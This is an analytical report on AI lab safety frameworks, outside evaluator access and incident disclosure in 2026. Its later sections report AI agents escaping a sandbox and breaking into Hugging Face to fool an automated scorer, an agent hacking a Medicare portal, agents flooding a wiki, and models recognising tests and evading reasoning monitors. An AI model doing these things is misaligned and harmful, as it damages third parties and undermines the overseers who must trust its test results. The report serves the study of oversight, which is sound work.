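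OpenAI had made its main changes a year earlier. It had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Allowing high-risk models makes safety depend much more on the safeguards, but it isn't necessarily laxer, since a dangerous ability behind reliable safeguards may do less harm than a modest one with none.

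When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, it also stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were, an area in which recent ones had reached medium risk. The revision added categories for models that might copy themselves or conceal their abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the post concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

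Google DeepMind's framework has also grown to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that should reverse their "backsliding" on pause commitments, and says it is unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

Google's handling of a model update in February 2026 raises a separate question about whether it follows its own safety framework. The framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it supposedly ran on. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of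 Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that further evaluations had shown Deep Think to be safe. The following week it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but for that week the public had no evidence of them beyond Google's own statement.

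OpenAI and Anthropic both now refer to competitors in their commitments. OpenAI sets a strict rule but may relax it if a rival releases something similar. Anthropic starts from its own plans and promises to do more where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's version is more dangerous, because one reckless release could give every other developer an excuse to relax its own rules. Anthropic's version can only raise the standard, but it has no effect until someone establishes what the other companies are doing.

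In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted all the main developers to stop together on verifiable terms, and that none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

These conditions also fit poorly with the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back any model that crossed their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals might do. A company can avoid formally contradicting that promise by changing its thresholds. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

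### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered further safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

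OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the model's system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when strong hacking ability was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this autonomy in testing, that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

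Several things count in OpenAI's favour. It raised the problem itself in the document that accompanied the release. CAISI and UK AISI had early access to the model, and OpenAI had put much work into preventing customers from misusing it. OpenAI had also monitored the model's behaviour inside the company and seen little sign of misalignment.

But OpenAI conceded in the same document that this monitoring happened after the fact and would not have been adequate if the safeguards were required. It also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. Its reasoning was inconsistent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had reached the High level for hacking, so it cautiously assumed that it had. It couldn't measure autonomy properly either, but there it treated a lack of evidence as good enough. The system card even includes some contrary evidence,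 since CAISI had observed the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Government experts directed that work, so it doesn't show that the model can work independently, but it should have made OpenAI less confident in its conclusion.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode's president sits on the AI Safety Index panel, so these critics are not entirely independent of one another. OpenAI's position is still weak, because the company admits that the wording could be read as requiring the safeguards, and it announced its narrower reading on the day it released a model that would have failed the broader one. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

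The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The models involved were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't settle what OpenAI was obliged to do in February. But they had reportedly operated on their own for days, which sounds a lot like long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were. Critics also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that OpenAI didn't answer questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but acknowledged that it mentions flaws "of all severity levels",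 which might exclude the ones the agents used.

Between these two disputes, in May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had published a similar legal document before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. Separating the documents lets a company keep ambitious promises without risking a fine for each one it breaks. But its reputation may again be the only reason to keep the more ambitious ones.

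### Retreat or learning?

This record may show that companies set aside promises that conflict with a launch. Two policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted this in July 2024. As Gallagher recounts, they argued that the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, however sincere a company's founders were. Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. xAI, Google and OpenAI each had a product ready whose launch arguably conflicted with the company's framework, and each interpreted the framework in a way that allowed the launch.

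Much of this evidence comes from the Midas Project, though, which looks for violations and has no reason to record the times a company followed its rules. If a company delayed a launch by a month for more testing, there would be little public record of it. One prominent counterexample is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release even though its own policy didn't require it to. That decision is encouraging about Anthropic in April 2026, but it isn't evidence that promises work, because Anthropic hadn't promised to withhold the model.

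The other reading is that companies revise their frameworks because they are learning. Nobody had run a policy like this before 2023, so it would be surprising if the first drafts had been right. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and used its public log to report several shortfalls that it judged to pose minimal risk. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That explanation is plausible, but the change also made the rule easier to keep. Many later revisions likewise have a plausible justification and make the rules easier to keep, so it's hard to tell from the text alone which are honest corrections and which are retreats.

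Supporters of the commitments can also point out that the practices have spread widely. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and within two years most of the leading American developers had a framework of their own. Government scientists in two countries now test models before release, and neither country had an organisation for this in early 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The White House commitments were not the only cause, since companies also had commercial reasons to test their products and governments were building their own institutes. But two rounds of public promises probably contributed something, and legislators would have found it harder to require safety frameworks if no company had written one.

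Both readings are partly right, and they mostly apply to different promises. Companies now test for more and publish more, including findings that embarrass them, such as OpenAI's description of the weaknesses in its monitoring. They have retreated mostly on promises to hold back a model. The loss of the pause pledges is hard to describe as learning about AI risk, because Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It didn't expect its rivals to stop as well, and nothing it had learned suggested that the danger was smaller than it had thought in 2023. In the policy that replaced the pledge, Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments were adequate.

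## Do outside evaluators make companies' own safety checks reliable?

Outside evaluators make a company's safety checks more reliable, but only on the questions the company lets them examine. In 2026 they found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own models. They also revealed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. The companies still choose the evaluators, decide what they see and can redact much of the evidence, so readers who doubt a company often have to trust the evaluator instead.

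### What an evaluator needs

Outside evaluators used to mostly test models shortly before release. OpenAI has let outside teams do this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Evaluators need a copy of the model and enough computing power and time to test it.

Outside evaluators have often had little time for testing. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, said in 2025 that it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

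Outside evaluators miss a lot even when they have plenty of time with the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm, and an evaluator can't learn about those by questioning the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but July's events support it.

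To examine the company as well as the model, an evaluator needs internal records, earlier versions of the model and staff who will answer questions. It also needs income that doesn't depend on its findings, and the freedom to publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators also need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, also wants repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team needs to be able to run the same test to check whether a result was a mistake.

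METR has strong financial independence from the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that it relies on donations and takes no fee from them. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months of 2026. Its operational independence is weaker. Developers give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for research, engineering and evaluations. Without their cooperation, it would have much less to evaluate.

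In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. That standard is reasonable for an established profession. It would be hard to apply where few people can do the work, but that shortage doesn't make the ties harmless.

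### Who controls the evidence

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on quite different terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
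| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to agreed questions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, and controls the use of what its employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, and bars results on internal-only models |
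| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to study models' inner workings during training | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays; its own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. The company provides equipment and workspace, and likens the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the regulator, has a legal right to be there and can initiate penalties. METR is there with Anthropic's permission, and as Gyges points out, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

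OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. An earlier post by one of them, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff involved and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week pilot began in early December, so it includes Christmas and New Year.

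NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot may satisfy the accord companies signed at the White House in September but not Altman's earlier pledge. He still welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

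The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and an unreleased model was involved in the July break-in. The public will therefore learn least about the models that can do harm before outsiders know they exist. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

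Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish something it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned to Apollo's staff that a monitor was off for a week in October. If OpenAI declines to confirm a remark, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets a company keep a true remark out of a report by staying silent.

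OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo, Transluce and METR can also tell readers when a company's redactions affected their conclusions. This may be their most useful right, because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least be more cautious about the rest.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is less of an outside check. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

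Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Every outsider with a login adds an account that attackers could steal. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Such risks are a reason to vet staff and keep the work on site, but a weaker reason to ban publishing results about a whole class of models.

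Officials can withhold findings from government tests too. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI ran separate tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They published the technical details in a joint report in November 2024, four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing such findings.

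A developer can decline to continue any of these arrangements, including those with governments. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots will expire on their own. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what evaluators can achieve with deep access. Such a speedup matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready or outsiders notice.

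METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power used in training, staff numbers, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of their performance.

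METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to "well-specified" tasks, which have clear answers, and may not hold for messier work. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

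The exact figure depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

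METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

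Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these judgments. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

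Anthropic's reason is credible. A detailed account of how it speeds up its research would help rivals do the same, which people worried about a race should not want. But Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to keep such information from competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. The study began two months before Anthropic announced its October terms, in which it promises to make only narrow redactions. METR's next reports should show how narrow those redactions are.

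### The August risk report

METR also compared the report Anthropic published in August with a private version of it. In the public version, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

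Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

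That criticizes the wording but doesn't show that the public statement was false. The statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. A reader could reasonably have imagined a smaller number.

Anthropic and METR use a factor of two to measure different things, though. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the current rate of progress with an earlier one. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of roughly 1.7, which is less than two. METR's headline estimate therefore doesn't by itself contradict the August report. The private version is a better reason to think the public wording is incomplete, and only someone with access could have read it.

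METR and Anthropic mostly agreed about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

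METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without saying its August report was wrong.

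The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic may have planned the statement anyway. It also had reason to be careful because investors can sue over a misleading listing document.

### What a reader without access could have known

An outsider could have worked out that progress was probably speeding up, but not how strong the evidence was. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. That argument is much harder to defend given the scores of unreleased models. Brinsa identifies the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful internal data, because it lets an evaluator place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

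A diligent reader could already have found Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the company had given a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 is not dramatically higher. Its report was valuable mainly because an organisation with no shares in Anthropic had examined the company's data and broadly agreed with it, though it disagreed about the threshold.

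That reader could not have known that the private risk report was less certain than the public one. No one outside can yet judge the evidence that METR found most persuasive. Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain unsure how to weigh it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let Congress see the evidence without Anthropic having to give it to competitors.

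### Why a clean test result proves little

METR was looking for something that leaves traces in company records. In most safety testing, evaluators look for behaviour that may never appear during the test, so a good result is much harder to interpret.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 tasks and it behaves well in all of them. If it misbehaved once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly one in 1,000. But if a company uses the model for a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 incidents daily. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about three million clean results.

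This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model treats them the same way. Both assumptions are unsafe if a model can recognise a test. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. More tests of the same kind therefore add less confidence than the calculation suggests, because the model may recognise all of them. These findings don't show that the model behaves badly when it detects no oversight.

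Capability tests have a related problem. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, it may be incapable of doing so, or the testers may not have found the right tools or instructions. A skilled criminal with six months might do better than a skilled tester with two weeks. A success is much more informative, since one break-in proves that the model can do it.

To show that a model is safe, a developer needs a positive argument, often called a safety case, that explains why harm is unlikely and gives evidence for each step. Apollo's work at OpenAI is closer to this than most testing. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that someone could detect the reasoning behind it.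 The second claim still rests on not finding subversion. But an evaluator can check the first and third against training data and records of real use, which a test of the finished model wouldn't reveal.

### What voluntary access has achieved

Voluntary access has let outside evaluators find problems they could not have found without a company's cooperation. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and, according to METR, also reported new vulnerabilities when they published their results in October. These exercises are among the clearest successes of voluntary evaluation, because a company can fix vulnerabilities in its monitoring even if no one has established how dangerous its models are.

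Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a METR pilot. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the companies as well as individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a model release. The companies decided which private information METR could publish, but no law had required these competitors to give it any access.

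METR has also criticised a company and been invited back. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more data on the same subject. This is evidence against the claim that evaluators must be gentle to keep their access, but one company's conduct over one year doesn't show how it would treat a finding that threatened a major launch.

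### How current practice compares with proposed audit levels

Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on which he was lead author, proposed four levels of audit. At the lowest level, which matched the best practice of the time, auditors briefly check particular systems with limited access to private information.

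OpenAI's pilots still belong there, or slightly above, because they are short, each covers a narrow question, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. METR's study at Anthropic went further. METR staff spent eleven weeks on site and could compare a private risk report with the public one, the kind of depth the second level requires. But that level also requires assessing the whole company, and METR examined only one risk. With continuing employee-like access, METR might reach the second level at Anthropic during 2027.

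No current arrangement comes close to the top level, which requires continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. METR took Anthropic's benchmark records largely as given, and would have had trouble noticing if someone had altered them. There is no sign that anyone did, but an audit that relies on the company's honesty gives little protection against dishonest companies, which most need auditing.

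A more modest proposal would make existing evaluations easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did this, readers could easily tell whether a report followed six weeks of restricted access or a year with few limits.

A company that reached the highest audit level could still release a model that its auditors thought dangerous. Some bills in Congress would have the government license private assessors and give them a legal role. For now, the power to order an audit lies mostly with the companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor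 chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about a safety lapse that Anthropic had disclosed, noted that the trust had not asked for one.

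## How well has incident reporting worked?

Voluntary reporting brought several serious AI failures to light in 2026, but often weeks or months after they happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July break-in on the day it found the connection, though by then Hugging Face had already discovered and stopped the attack. Australia's government waited nearly three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare website. These are the two cases with the fullest public timelines:

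| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July, after earlier warnings | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from Australia's government |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from Australia's government |

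### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen passwords and other credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

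OpenAI missed chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test that they then allowed to continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down but resumed the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

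In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI left out the earlier alerts. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after it had been contained and the FBI alerted.

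California's law on frontier AI didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By KQED's reading, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Required reports go to a state emergency office, not to the public. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but his work on the subject isn't finished.

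### Three months to learn of the Medicare breach

The Medicare breach began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

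The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded it, another 29 before the email, and another 14 before the announcement. A 72-hour reporting deadline, as in some federal proposals, would have brought the email forward by about 26 days if it had run from 12 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report a breach before noticing it.

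The 29-day delay is the hardest part to excuse. OpenAI's email said the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed, so a criminal might have been able to use it all summer. OpenAI can move much faster. In July, after its agents had exploited a software flaw, it told the software's maker about the flaw one day after finding the damage. When it published its report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks but hadn't told Australia.

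OpenAI did offer the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The government was also slow to pass on the warning. But OpenAI could have contacted the AI Safety Institute or the cyber security office directly, and both would have known nine days earlier.

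Australia has no dedicated AI law that could have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. California's law wouldn't have required a report either, if KQED describes it correctly, because nobody has alleged that the breach caused injury or catastrophic harm.

### The cases OpenAI published later

Another case became public when Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, OpenAI appears to have known about the posts well before Reuters did. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such incidents.

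That defence is partly fair. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Still, a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been filling the site with posts.

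OpenAI promised a disclosure framework and followed through. On 16 September it published six cases and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It added four more in October, bringing its total to 19, including cases it had disclosed on other occasions. OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical", but it discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It's encouraging that OpenAI published cases nobody had forced it to reveal, but a warning that comes several months late is of little use to a victim who needs to change a password.

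Anthropic has made comparable disclosures, though with less public detail about when it knew and whom it told. In July, it revealed that its models had broken into three companies. KQED describes an earlier case, from April, in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system and it went further than asked, finding a way to the wider internet. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures.

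### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at the company and received about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's own report.

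METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas people had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the models' aim. OpenAI said in July and again in August that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better won't stop an agent that is trying to manipulate the grading.

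METR could not investigate how OpenAI had responded, because OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July and excluded the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check the report's claims. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly verified what its staff knew at each stage, which is the most important information for judging whether it reported in time.

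METR acknowledged other weaknesses. There was so much material that the researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if it had. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important redaction.

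METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's conduct gives some grounds for optimism. It invited the researchers back twice, to answer questions and to fill gaps they had pointed out, and gave them many more transcripts. But an investigator that depends on invitations always has to consider how its reports will affect future ones.

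### Lawsuits and new laws

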